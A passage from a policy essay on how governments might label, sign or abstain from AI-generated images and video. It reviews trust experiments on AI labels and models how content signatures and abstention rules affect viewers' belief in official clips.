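Promptly labelling AI-made material does not always protect trust in the publisher. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust* (2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed using AI were trusted less, apparently because others saw their work as less legitimate. The paper also reports mixed results in advertising.

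The CDC may have escaped this penalty because its reputation does not depend on who draws its posters, whereas a journalist's depends much more on who did the reporting and writing. According to Long and colleagues, Toff and Simon found that Americans considered news articles labelled as AI-generated less trustworthy than the same articles without a label, but no less accurate or fair.

A labelled AI video may hurt a minister who posts it more than it would hurt a health agency. In Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024), Scott Brennen of New York University describes tests of disclosure labels in which "AI labels hurt candidates that use generative AI". This finding may not carry over fully to ministers, because campaign advertisements are already more suspect than government announcements.

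The stated reason for using AI also affects how people react. Li and Lu (2026), in *Perceived Legitimacy Matters*, ran an online experiment on news images with 1,171 people. AI-generated images lowered trust in the news organisation compared with real photographs, no matter how the organisation disclosed them. But people reacted better when the organisation said it used AI to protect victims' privacy than when it said it did so to save money or gave only a simple disclaimer.

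A ministry that makes an exception for AI-made pictures that protect a vulnerable person should therefore give the reason on the label. It would still lose some trust, because even the best explanation did not raise trust to the level of a real photograph. A ministry that uses AI to save money has no comparable reason to give.

### Labels that people miss

A label can affect only people who notice it. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) gave 2,870 British adults an article about protests in California from The Conversation, a news site written by academics. Some saw the original news agency photograph, and others a close copy made with the image generator DALL·E. Half of each group also saw a line under the picture crediting the photographer or identifying the image as AI-generated. Everyone could then ask for the site's newsletter.

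Neither the AI picture nor the label measurably changed sign-up rates, which ranged from 36.5% to 39.3%. The experiment was large enough to rule out moderate effects but not a change of a few percentage points.

Participants then had to say yes or no when asked whether the picture was AI-generated. Of those who had seen the real photograph without a credit, 47% said yes, compared with 52% of those who had seen the AI picture with its label. Many were probably guessing, since they had to choose an answer. Even so, nearly half the people who saw the label gave the wrong answer a few minutes later, despite spending an average of more than 90 seconds on the page.

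People's responses were linked more to their beliefs about the picture than to its real origin. Adena and colleagues report that sign-ups and ratings of the site's quality were about 10 percentage points lower among people who thought the picture was AI-made, even when it was a real photograph. This does not prove that the belief caused the difference, because people who already distrust a site may be quicker to suspect its pictures and less keen on its newsletter.

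The researchers used the random assignment of labels to estimate how believing the picture was AI-made affected people's responses. They estimated that this belief lowered ratings of the site among people whom the label persuaded, but the estimate for sign-ups was too imprecise to support a conclusion. The method assumes that the label changes opinions only by changing what people believe about the picture, but at least one participant took it to mean that AI had written the whole article. A ministry could meet the same misunderstanding if it put a labelled AI illustration beside a warning that its own experts had written.

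Adena and colleagues also say that AI pictures attract readers who don't notice they are AI-made, but their comparison does not support this. They compared people who misjudged the picture, so the AI group thought it was real and the photograph group thought it was AI-made. The AI group's higher sign-ups therefore reflect the same gap between people who thought the picture was real and people who doubted it. Among people with the same belief, the picture's actual origin made no systematic difference.

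### Text, pictures and the claims beside them

Labels seem to matter least for written arguments. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos and colleagues had 1,601 Americans read messages about public policies. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average. The labels did not measurably change this effect or how accurate people judged the messages to be, even though more than nine in ten people who saw a label believed it.

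Readers can judge an argument without knowing who wrote it. But a photograph's value as evidence comes from a camera having been at the scene, so an AI label takes that value away. Scientific claims may fall in between, since most readers can't check them and have to rely on the source.

For short texts about science, labels may even mislead readers. In an experiment with 433 people, Lin and Zhang found that disclosing AI made correct information less credible and false information more credible. If a health ministry labels AI-written advice, some people could stop believing true advice, and the same labels might not help people reject false advice elsewhere. That is a reason to use the EU's exemption for text that an official has properly reviewed.

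Longer explanations do not reliably remove the penalty for labeling. Long and colleagues cite work by Altay and Gilardi in which people assumed that an "AI-generated" label meant full automation, and the penalty disappeared once researchers explained that AI had played a limited part. But in Prajod's *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), which studied 40 readers of news articles, trust fell only when the disclosure was detailed, not when it was one line long. Both kinds made readers check the sources more, which a public body might welcome. The small sample makes this weak evidence against detailed labels, and the study covered articles, not pictures.

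Labeling a picture as AI-generated often makes people doubt the text next to it, even when the text is true. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments in which 11,044 people judged political news posts. As intended, labels made people less likely to think AI-generated images were authentic, but they also made people less likely to believe or share the posts, including those with true claims.

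For *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images* (2025), Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues asked 1,354 people in the United States and the EU to judge whether posts were true. People correctly rejected 84.9% of false claims with AI pictures when the pictures were labeled, up from 82.1% without labels. But labels also made people less likely to believe true claims with AI pictures, and overall, people who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true posts from false ones.

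People seem to treat an "AI-generated" label as a sign that the claim is false. That is a serious disadvantage for a ministry, whose warnings should nearly all be true. A labelled synthetic picture of a flooded street could make people less likely to believe the evacuation notice beside it.

Studies disagree about the effects of these labels. In *It Works When It Works* (2025), Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong found that labels on political images changed people's beliefs about how the images were made, but not about whether they were true. A label's effect on belief in a true claim probably depends on how much the claim relies on the image, though nobody seems to have tested this.

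### Whether labels make other pictures seem real

If people get used to labels on AI-made pictures, they may take a missing label as a sign that a picture is real. Researchers call this the implied authenticity effect. It is a particular risk on social media, where platforms label only some AI-made pictures.

Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (2026), tested the effect of labels on 877 Instagram users in Germany. Each saw 12 posts, six with real news photographs and six with pictures that AI had made or altered. One group saw no labels. In the other two groups, three of the AI pictures, chosen at random, were labelled "AI-generated" for one group and "Misleading" for the other. Participants then rated whether the event in each picture had really happened, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

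Labels lowered belief in the labelled pictures by about 0.09, regardless of the label's wording. Among people who saw labels, belief in the unlabelled pictures rose by 0.019, about a fifth as much. The rise was clearer for real photographs (0.024) than for unlabelled AI pictures (0.011, which could be chance), but the study was too small to show that the two rises differed.

These figures give a rough idea of how many fakes a platform has to label to do more good than harm. If each label lowers belief in a fake by 0.09, and seeing labels elsewhere raises belief in each unlabelled fake by 0.019, the two effects cancel out when the platform labels about one fake in six. Above that share, labels lower belief in fakes overall. Most of the platforms that Indicator and Rijsbosch and colleagues tested label more than one AI-made post in six. But the calculation assumes that the increase for unlabelled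 fakes stays the same whatever share the platform labels, and Pawelczyk and colleagues measured it only with half of the fakes labelled.

Sanderson and colleagues found that labelling had almost no overall effect on how people judged unlabelled AI images. They suggest that seeing labelled images made people think later unlabelled ones were more likely to be human-made, but also made them more sceptical of images in general, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Scepticism seems to have been the stronger effect among Wolf and colleagues' participants, who doubted ordinary videos after watching disclosed AI ones. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found, like Pawelczyk and colleagues, that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic.

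The size and even the direction of the effect may depend on the audience. The participants in Pawelczyk and colleagues' study were 31 years old on average and good with the internet, and almost none were over 55. Older people, whom officials often need to reach in an emergency, could react differently.

A public body can label every synthetic picture it posts on its own account. If it does, people who take its unlabelled pictures for photographs will be right. But a forger who imitates the public body can leave the label off, and viewers who know that the body labels its AI pictures may then take the forgery for a photograph. None of these experiments tested this. Pawelczyk and colleagues blurred the account names and Höltervennhoff and colleagues hid them, so participants didn't know who had posted the pictures.

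Marking real pictures as well might help. Pawelczyk and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Pennycook and colleagues in which warnings on some false headlines made the unmarked ones seem more accurate. The effect disappeared when the researchers also put "Verified" marks on true headlines. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest testing a similar mark for pictures, such as "Human-made".

### Wrong and missing labels

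Staff will sometimes forget a label or put one on a real photograph, and platforms will add wrong labels too. To test the effects of such errors, Höltervennhoff and colleagues gave a third of their participants a flawed labelling system that left a third of the AI pictures unlabelled and marked a third of the real photographs "AI-generated".

People still relied on the labels. Participants more often believed the false claims accompanying AI pictures when the labels were missing. Wrong labels on real photographs did not measurably change people's judgments overall, but most photographs in that group had no label, which could have hidden an effect.

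Another result may matter more to press offices that publish no AI pictures. People who saw labels, whether accurate or not, were more likely than the control group to believe false claims illustrated with real photographs, such as old pictures in a new context. They may have taken a missing label as a sign that the claim was true, or focused so much on spotting AI that they forgot about older tricks. A government campaign that teaches people to look for AI labels should therefore also teach them to check when and where a photograph was taken.

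The public likes labels more than these results justify. Of the 897 participants who had seen labels, 76% wanted them on real platforms. When asked which error was worse, 34% chose a missing label on an AI picture, 17% chose a wrong label on a real one, and 47% thought both were equally bad.

Trust in labels may also be fragile. Höltervennhoff and colleagues held focus groups with 18 people, many of whom said errors would make them lose confidence in the labels. One said, "if it even happens once then no trust". A few said mistakes could also damage trust in whoever published the picture, especially an otherwise credible institution. This fits the late-disclosure result for the CDC, although people often predict harsher reactions than they later have.

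Real photographs wrongly labeled as AI-made worried the focus groups less, because other evidence of the same event often exists. But one group feared that such labels could make people question history, including the Holocaust. Governments have reason to take this error seriously, since an official photograph may be the only picture of a closed meeting or a military strike.

### How little research uses a government as the sender

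Long and colleagues seem to have run the only published experiment on how labelling AI-made visual material affects trust in a public body. Their posts were health graphics, so the results are weak evidence about realistic pictures of people or events. The table shows that there is less evidence for material that is closer to official pictures.

| Study | Sender that participants saw | Labelled material | Effect on the message | Effect on trust in the sender |
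|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and colleagues | CDC | Health graphics | Slightly less credible | None if labelled at once; lower if exposed later |
| Li and Lu | News organisation | News images | Not reported | Lower than with real photographs |
| Adena and colleagues | The Conversation | One news picture | Not measured | Little change on average |
| Gallegos and colleagues | None | Policy arguments | None measurable | Not measured |
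| Pawelczyk and colleagues | Hidden | Pictures in social media posts | Less belief that the event happened | Not measured |
| Höltervennhoff and colleagues | Hidden | Pictures in social media posts | Less belief in claims, true or false | Not measured in the survey |

Public administration journals have begun to study AI in government, but mostly its use in writing. *When GenAI writes public foresight reports* (2025), in *Public Policy and Administration*, describes an experiment with 307 people on whether authorship affects how convincing people find government reports about the future and how willing they are to read them. Readers of these reports have time to weigh an argument, unlike someone who glances at a picture on a phone.

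Surveys show that people's support for government use of AI depends on the task. gfs.bern's *Differentiated attitudes among the population towards the use of AI* (2025) reports a survey of about 1,000 people, conducted for the Swiss Federal Chancellery in late 2024. Only 39% supported the use of AI in official communication in principle, but 80% approved of it for translations and 44% for drafting replies to citizens. Respondents wanted competent people to check the results and officials to stay responsible for them.

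Respondents were cautious on average, answering 3.95 on a scale from 0 (use no AI if possible) to 10 (use as much as possible), according to Keller's slides on the survey, *Was denkt die Bevölkerung zu KI in der Behördenkommunikation?* Opponents feared that notices about AI could themselves reduce trust in the authorities, much as the experiments suggest. Keller illustrated the slides with AI-made pictures and disclosed this in a line on the last slide, where many viewers would miss it.

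Charities, like governments, depend on public trust, so their campaigns offer some real-world evidence. In addition to the University of East Anglia findings, Crisis Response Journal's *Efficiency or ethics* reports that nearly 70% of the charities' AI images were meant to look like photographs, and that organisations faced a backlash even when they had labelled them. When the images were unlabelled, commenters tried to work out whether they were artificial and argued about nothing else. The study cannot show whether labels reduced the backlash, because organisations chose which images to label and may have labelled the riskier ones.

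## Signing, abstaining or both

No experiment seems to have compared a ministry that signs its pictures with one that abstains from synthetic media or one that does both. Simple arithmetic with illustrative numbers can still show how the two commitments interact.

### A small model

Suppose a realistic video clip bears a ministry's name. Let c be the chance that the clip comes from the ministry, and q the share of the ministry's realistic clips that show things that did not happen. Cartoons and diagrams don't count towards q, because hardly anyone takes them for a record of events, but the White House's picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong in tears would.

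If every clip that comes from someone else is false, the chance that the event in the clip happened is c(1 − q).

In a hypothetical example, 60% of unsigned clips bearing a ministry's name really come from it, as do 98% of clips with a valid signature. The remaining 2% allows for stolen keys and misread signature checks. The example also assumes that the ministry fabricates a tenth of its realistic clips unless it abstains from synthetic media, in which case it fabricates none.

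| Policy | c | q | Chance that the event happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| Abstaining only | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Signing only | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| Both | 0.98 | 0 | 0.98 |

Signing helps much more than abstaining here because forgers make most of the fabricated clips. Of every 100 unsigned clips bearing the ministry's name, forgers made 40 and the ministry fabricated six. If the ministry fabricated more than about 39% of its realistic clips, abstaining would help more than signing. Someone who watches a clip on the ministry's own website may already be 98% sure where it came from, so signing adds nothing for that viewer, while abstaining adds ten points.

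Signing and abstaining also reinforce each other. Abstaining adds six points without a signature and almost ten with one, because the ministry's own fakes matter more when viewers are sure that a clip comes from the ministry.

The model overstates the benefits of both policies. A ministry can film a staged scene or put the wrong caption on real footage without publishing any synthetic media. Viewers also have to guess c and q, and someone who has just read about one doctored photograph may guess far too high. The figures for signing apply only to people who receive the signature and check it.

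The same model covers labelled use. Viewers can set labelled clips aside, so only fakes that have lost their labels mislead them. If the ministry signs, a tenth of its clips are synthetic and half the labels survive, the chance that an unlabelled clip shows a real event is about 0.93. If nine labels in ten survive, it is about 0.97, nearly as good as abstaining. But the model leaves out an effect seen in the label experiments, that labels can also make people doubt true claims beside the picture.

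### What a missing signature tells a viewer

Most people will see a copy with no signature. Suppose the ministry signs a share s of its clips, and a share d of those signatures reaches the viewer (d is close to what Jia and colleagues call durability). A share 1 − sd of the ministry's clips then arrives unsigned, as does every forgery. The odds that an unsigned clip is genuine are therefore the odds before checking for a signature, multiplied by 1 − sd.

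| Share signed (s) | Share of signatures that arrive (d) | Odds multiplied by | Chance that an unsigned clip is genuine, starting from 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 57% |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.525 | 44% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 7% |

The top row is probably closest to the present, since most platforms and chat apps strip credentials. A viewer who finds no signature on a clip there learns almost nothing. In the bottom row, the same viewer can reject the clip with some confidence. A ministry can't reach the bottom row if apps strip its signatures or if it signs only half its output, as it might in a partial trial.

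d also depends on the route, and can be close to 1 on the ministry's own website and close to 0 in a family chat group. A ministry can therefore truthfully promise that every picture on its website is signed, and people can treat an unsigned one there as suspicious. If it announced that real ministry pictures always have a signature, it would teach people to reject genuine flood warnings forwarded by relatives.

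Google (2025) built a similar distinction into its Pixel 10 phone. Because of the implied authenticity effect of AI labels, the company wants people to sort media by whether it has verifiable proof of how it was made, instead of into "AI" and "not AI". A file without proof is then considered unproven, not necessarily fake.

People may distrust real pictures because they are unsigned. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) summarises research on the opposite error with warning labels, where items without a warning gained credibility even after researchers had explained the labelling policy. If explanations work as poorly for signatures, a ministry's notice that a missing signature proves nothing about other people's recordings will help less than it should. The notice takes only one sentence, so the ministry should publish it anyway.

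### Signing without abstaining

The argument for signing alone is that a manifest can record the use of AI. A ministry could then publish whatever synthetic media it found useful, and anyone who wanted to could look up how it was made.

This works for people who see the record. With d at 0.1, nine of every ten copies of a synthetic official clip would circulate without the statement that AI made it. If a journalist then asked the press office whether the clip was the ministry's, the truthful answer would be yes, and a careless journalist might take that as confirmation that the event happened.

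The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) rejected a similar argument two decades ago, over the Medicare news stories with the hired narrator. According to Poling's (2005) GAO testimony, *Video News Releases*, the health department had told the television stations where the material came from. GAO did not accept this as disclosure because the intended audience was viewers, who had no way of knowing. Even some stations said they had misread the label or taken the Medicare story for independent reporting. Viewers are in much the same position when a platform reads a manifest but never displays it.

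On paper, the Pentagon combines signing with a ban on synthetic images that people could mistake for photographs. Under the Department of Defense's *Public Affairs Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), staff must ask whether people could confuse a photorealistic product with a photograph. If so, they must rework it until nobody would, even after another user has removed the label or metadata. They must also disclose the use of AI, and "to the extent possible" they should attach durable Content Credentials to all imagery, whether or not AI had a part in it.

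That test is good for any press office because it depends on what the picture will look like once the office no longer controls it. It permits a poster that mixes photographs with obviously drawn elements, and it would have ruled out the tearful arrest picture.

A body that rarely makes realistic synthetic media gains little from a formal rule against it. If q is already 0.01, abstaining adds one percentage point. But the body also gives up almost nothing by adopting the rule, and it can cite the rule when asked whether it makes such media.

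### Abstaining without signing

Abstention has no certificates to expire and nothing for platforms to strip out. It works best where people already know the source, such as on a government website or in a minister's live press conference. A searchable gallery of originals can also raise c without cryptography. For a small council, an abstention rule and a gallery are probably the right place to start.

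However, the rule does not stop an impostor from copying the council's crest. Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether the council is following it. Suppose a viewer thinks there is a one in five chance that a ministry is ignoring its rule, and that if so, it fabricates a tenth of its clips. The viewer should then set q to 0.02 instead of 0, which lowers a signed clip's score from 0.98 to 0.96.

Many people will be more suspicious than that, even of a body that behaves perfectly. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), an earlier write-up of Höltervennhoff and colleagues' labelling experiment, reports that among participants who saw a labelling system that made no mistakes, 67% said they had noticed AI pictures without a label, and 49% thought some human-made pictures were wrongly labelled.

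Signing can make abstention easier to check. An auditor can examine a camera's signed manifest and the list of later edits, and a ministry that falsely signs a picture as taken by a camera cannot blame an outsider for the claim. Abstention also makes signatures easier to interpret. If a ministry never signs realistic synthetic media, a viewer who sees its name on a clip does not have to open the details to learn whether AI made it.

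### When an official denies a real recording

Neither commitment stops a minister from calling a leaked recording fake, because the ministry did not publish it.

A signing policy could even let the minister argue that a real recording would be signed. This is a bad argument because secret recordings are never signed (s = 0), so a missing signature leaves the odds unchanged. It might still persuade people whom the government has taught to look for signatures.

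The commitments limit what officials can say about their own recordings. If a police force signs body-camera video as it is recorded and later releases it, a minister will struggle to call the video a forgery, though the force still decides whether to release it. An abstention rule that covers memes also removes the excuse the White House used in January 2026, that a realistic picture of a real arrest was only a joke.

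Leaked recordings need a separate commitment, which no government seems to have made. A public body could promise to publish its reasons whenever it calls a recording fake, and to give an outside examiner the material needed to test the claim, such as the minister's diary or clean samples of the minister's voice. While it is still checking, it would say that it does not know. This rule would have embarrassed the White House, which gave two conflicting answers about the bag dropped from a window.

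A determined liar would break this promise too. The promise would mostly help the officials around the liar, who could cite it when asked to repeat the denial. It would also shift some of the burden of proof away from the journalist or whistleblower with the genuine recording. They now bear most of what Ferrara calls an "epistemic tax", the extra effort and expense of establishing what happened once people doubt all evidence. But the experiments on false denials suggest that even a convincing examination would remove only part of the benefit of lying.

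### An old ban on propaganda

Governments have promised to restrain their own publicity before. The American ban on spending for unauthorised "publicity or propaganda" dates from 1951. *There Are No Federal Funds for Propaganda* (2026), an explainer from the nonprofit Protect Democracy, places the current version in section 718 of a fiscal 2026 spending law. In its decisions, GAO has identified three forbidden kinds of material: purely partisan communications, material that glorifies an agency or official, and covert propaganda, which hides the government's part in making it.

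An official who knowingly spends money that Congress has not provided faces up to two years in prison, a fine of up to $5,000, or both. Agencies must also discipline those responsible and report the violation to the president, Congress and the head of GAO. According to Protect Democracy, there is no minimum sum for a violation, and a single like or retweet by an agency can be one.

The ban on glorifying officials might cover some AI-made pictures of a heroic president, but GAO gives agencies wide freedom to promote their work. The ban on covert propaganda is clearer. GAO did not have to show that the Medicare stories were false, and Poling said it was not enough that their contents might be unobjectionable. An auditor enforcing a rule against realistic synthetic pictures would likewise not have to prove that anyone was deceived.

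Enforcement has been much weaker than the penalties suggest. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Public Relations and Propaganda*, no federal agency monitors the government's public relations, although members and committees of Congress can ask GAO to look into a case.

GAO ruled against the Medicare stories in 2004, but on 30 July the Justice Department (2004) told the health department that they were lawful. In January 2005 GAO also ruled against stories from the White House drug policy office, and in February it reminded every agency of the ban. The Justice Department responded in March with *Whether Appropriations May Be Used for Informational Video News Releases* (2005), a memo to lawyers across the executive branch. It argued that the ban applies only when an agency advocates a particular viewpoint, and that GAO's opinion did not bind the executive branch.

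The same department decides whether to prosecute, so officials who followed its advice had little reason to fear prison. That May, Congress addressed the narrow issue by forbidding agencies to pay for such stories unless the stories themselves included a clear notice of who had made them. The older ban has been in force since Truman's presidency, but it is still hard to enforce against an administration that interprets it differently.

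### The military's rule on altered pictures

The American military has had its own rule against altering official pictures since at least August 1995, the date of a directive that a Department of Defense (2005) manual cites. A later version in the department's *Visual Information (VI)* (2011) bans alterations except for specified corrections and enhancements, and states that "anything that weakens or casts doubt on" the credibility of official imagery "shall not be tolerated".

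The details would suit a civilian ministry rather well:

- Staff may correct contrast, colour, dust spots and noise, and may sharpen a picture.
- They must disclose any other enhancement in the caption, along with crops, and must not misrepresent the event.
- When they modify a picture, they must keep the original in the rawest format available.
- Recruiting and training material may use special effects and simulations if viewers can readily tell that it does not show a real event and the caption describes the enhancement.

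A version of the rule was in force in 2008, but the army broke it. In September it released altered photographs of two dead soldiers, and in November it released the portrait of General Dunwoody with the added flag. Both times Bob Owen, a photo editor at the San Antonio Express-News, spotted the change and alerted the Associated Press.

The agency's ban on Pentagon photographs lasted a week. McGinley (2008) reported in *AP Lifts Military Photo Ban* that it ended when the Pentagon gave an assurance that it would avoid distributing altered pictures and said it would remind the services of its own rule. The Associated Press also began requiring at least two editors to examine outside pictures closely in Photoshop. An attentive editor and a customer able to refuse the pictures secured the Pentagon's assurance within days, which thirteen years of written policy had not done.

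That outside pressure matters less for material that the Pentagon posts directly. Mediaite's *Defense Department Posts Video Littered With AI-Generated Images* describes a Pentagon video praising recruitment figures in which every picture of female soldiers had the watermark of Grok, an AI image generator. No news agency had to handle the video, so none could withdraw it. The 2025 instruction leaves oversight of such material to the department. The department's branches document their use of AI and report to the public affairs chief when asked, but the instruction doesn't require them to publish those records.

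The rule has still lasted far longer than President Biden's order on AI, which lasted less than fifteen months. One reason may be that the military needs it. According to the 2011 instruction, commanders make decisions from official pictures, and lives depend on their accuracy. A flood agency whose engineers work from its own photographs has a similar reason to keep them accurate under any minister. New rules continue to build on the old ones. *NGB Releases AI Guidance for Public Affairs* (Peck, 2026) describes a National Guard memo from July that supplements the department's guidance, though Guard offices around the country only have to consider adopting it.

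### Designing a promise that outsiders can check

The U.S. Congress' *Responsible and Ethical AI Labeling Act* (2025) shows what enforcement could look like. Bill Foster, a Democrat, and Pete Sessions, a Republican, introduced the bill in December 2025, and it does not appear to have become law. It would require labelling rather than abstention, but most of its provisions would work for either. It explicitly covers the president and vice president, and it applies to personal accounts when the content concerns official duties.

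The bill's best provision would require an office that broke the rule to retract the picture as far as possible, announce that it had violated the law, explain how it happened and, where appropriate, send a compliant version to the same audience.

Its audits are less convincing. Each agency head, the president and the vice president would publish an annual audit of their own compliance. Inspectors general and the head of GAO could also find violations, and GAO could order corrective action. But the Justice Department's 2005 memo shows how an administration might respond. Officials who broke the rule "may" face discipline.

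An independent auditor could do better by choosing a modest random sample of published pictures and asking the ministry for the camera originals. If a tenth of the ministry's realistic pictures were fabricated, as in the model, a sample of 30 would include at least one fake with a probability of 96%. If one in fifty were fabricated, the auditor would need about 150 pictures for a similar chance. A picture without an original would count as a failure, which would give the ministry a reason to keep its files. Random sampling would probably miss a single important fake, so the auditor should also examine any picture that someone has credibly disputed.

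A log of corrections is easy to keep and informative. It should list each picture the body withdrew or replaced, with the date, the reason and both versions. An empty log after several years suggests that the body was either very careful or not checking, and the audits should help people tell which. Outsiders should keep copies so that a later government can't delete entries unnoticed.

Penalties are hardest to apply to the most senior officials. For ministers, the realistic penalties are a public finding against them by a body they do not control and the refusal of news agencies to carry their pictures.

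To survive a change of government, a commitment should probably be in legislation, with an auditor who does not answer to the ministry. A new government could still ignore the spirit of the law. But while it could let an internal guideline lapse without telling anyone, it would have to repeal a statute in public, so people would know to stop relying on the commitment.

### The danger of a trusted state signature

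A reliable signature makes official lies more believable as well as official truths. In the model, signing without abstaining raises a viewer's belief in any clip from 0.54 to 0.88. The viewer cannot tell which clips the ministry fabricated, so belief rises as much for the fabricated tenth as for the rest. A government might also be more tempted to lie once people were more likely to believe its pictures.

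Technically, a signature only identifies the publisher, and belief in the content depends, as Young and colleagues put it, on how far the viewer trusts the signer. But participants in Feng and colleagues' experiment confused the credibility of the record with the credibility of the picture. Governments can reduce this confusion by using labels such as "Issued by the Ministry of Health", which state only what the signature shows, rather than "verified" or "authentic", which encourage people to believe the contents.

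Signing may not make official media more credible to people who distrust the state. *On-Device Watermarking* (2025) points out that a sceptic could think an image signed by a government institution is still AI-generated. It proposes a chip that signs the image inside the camera, as soon as the sensor's signal is digitised, so viewers would not have to rely on the institution's word. This would help against fabricated pictures but not staged ones. Jia and colleagues also note that a valid signed history can omit the event under dispute.

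Accountability is a better reply, since a ministry cannot easily disown a falsehood it has signed. But this deters officials only where courts, journalists or voters can act on the evidence. Ferrara warns that synthetic media could let authoritarian governments manufacture documents, testimony and "public consensus" at will. In such a country, a state signature would mainly help make the forgeries look official.

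The worst outcome would be for a state signature to become the test of what is real. A government could cause this by giving signed official footage a legal presumption of truth, or by pressing platforms to demote recordings without an approved signature. Witnesses to police violence would then depend on the police's employer for their recordings to be believed. American law has long limited a related power, the government's production of domestic news reports. Poling attributed these limits to a fear that such reports would infringe the freedom of the press, or at least look like an attempt to control public opinion.

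States that sign official media should therefore keep the same tools available to newspapers, opposition-run cities and ordinary witnesses. Courts should weigh a signed official video like any other evidence from an interested party. Outside verification is still necessary, as it was for the photograph of the graves at Minab.
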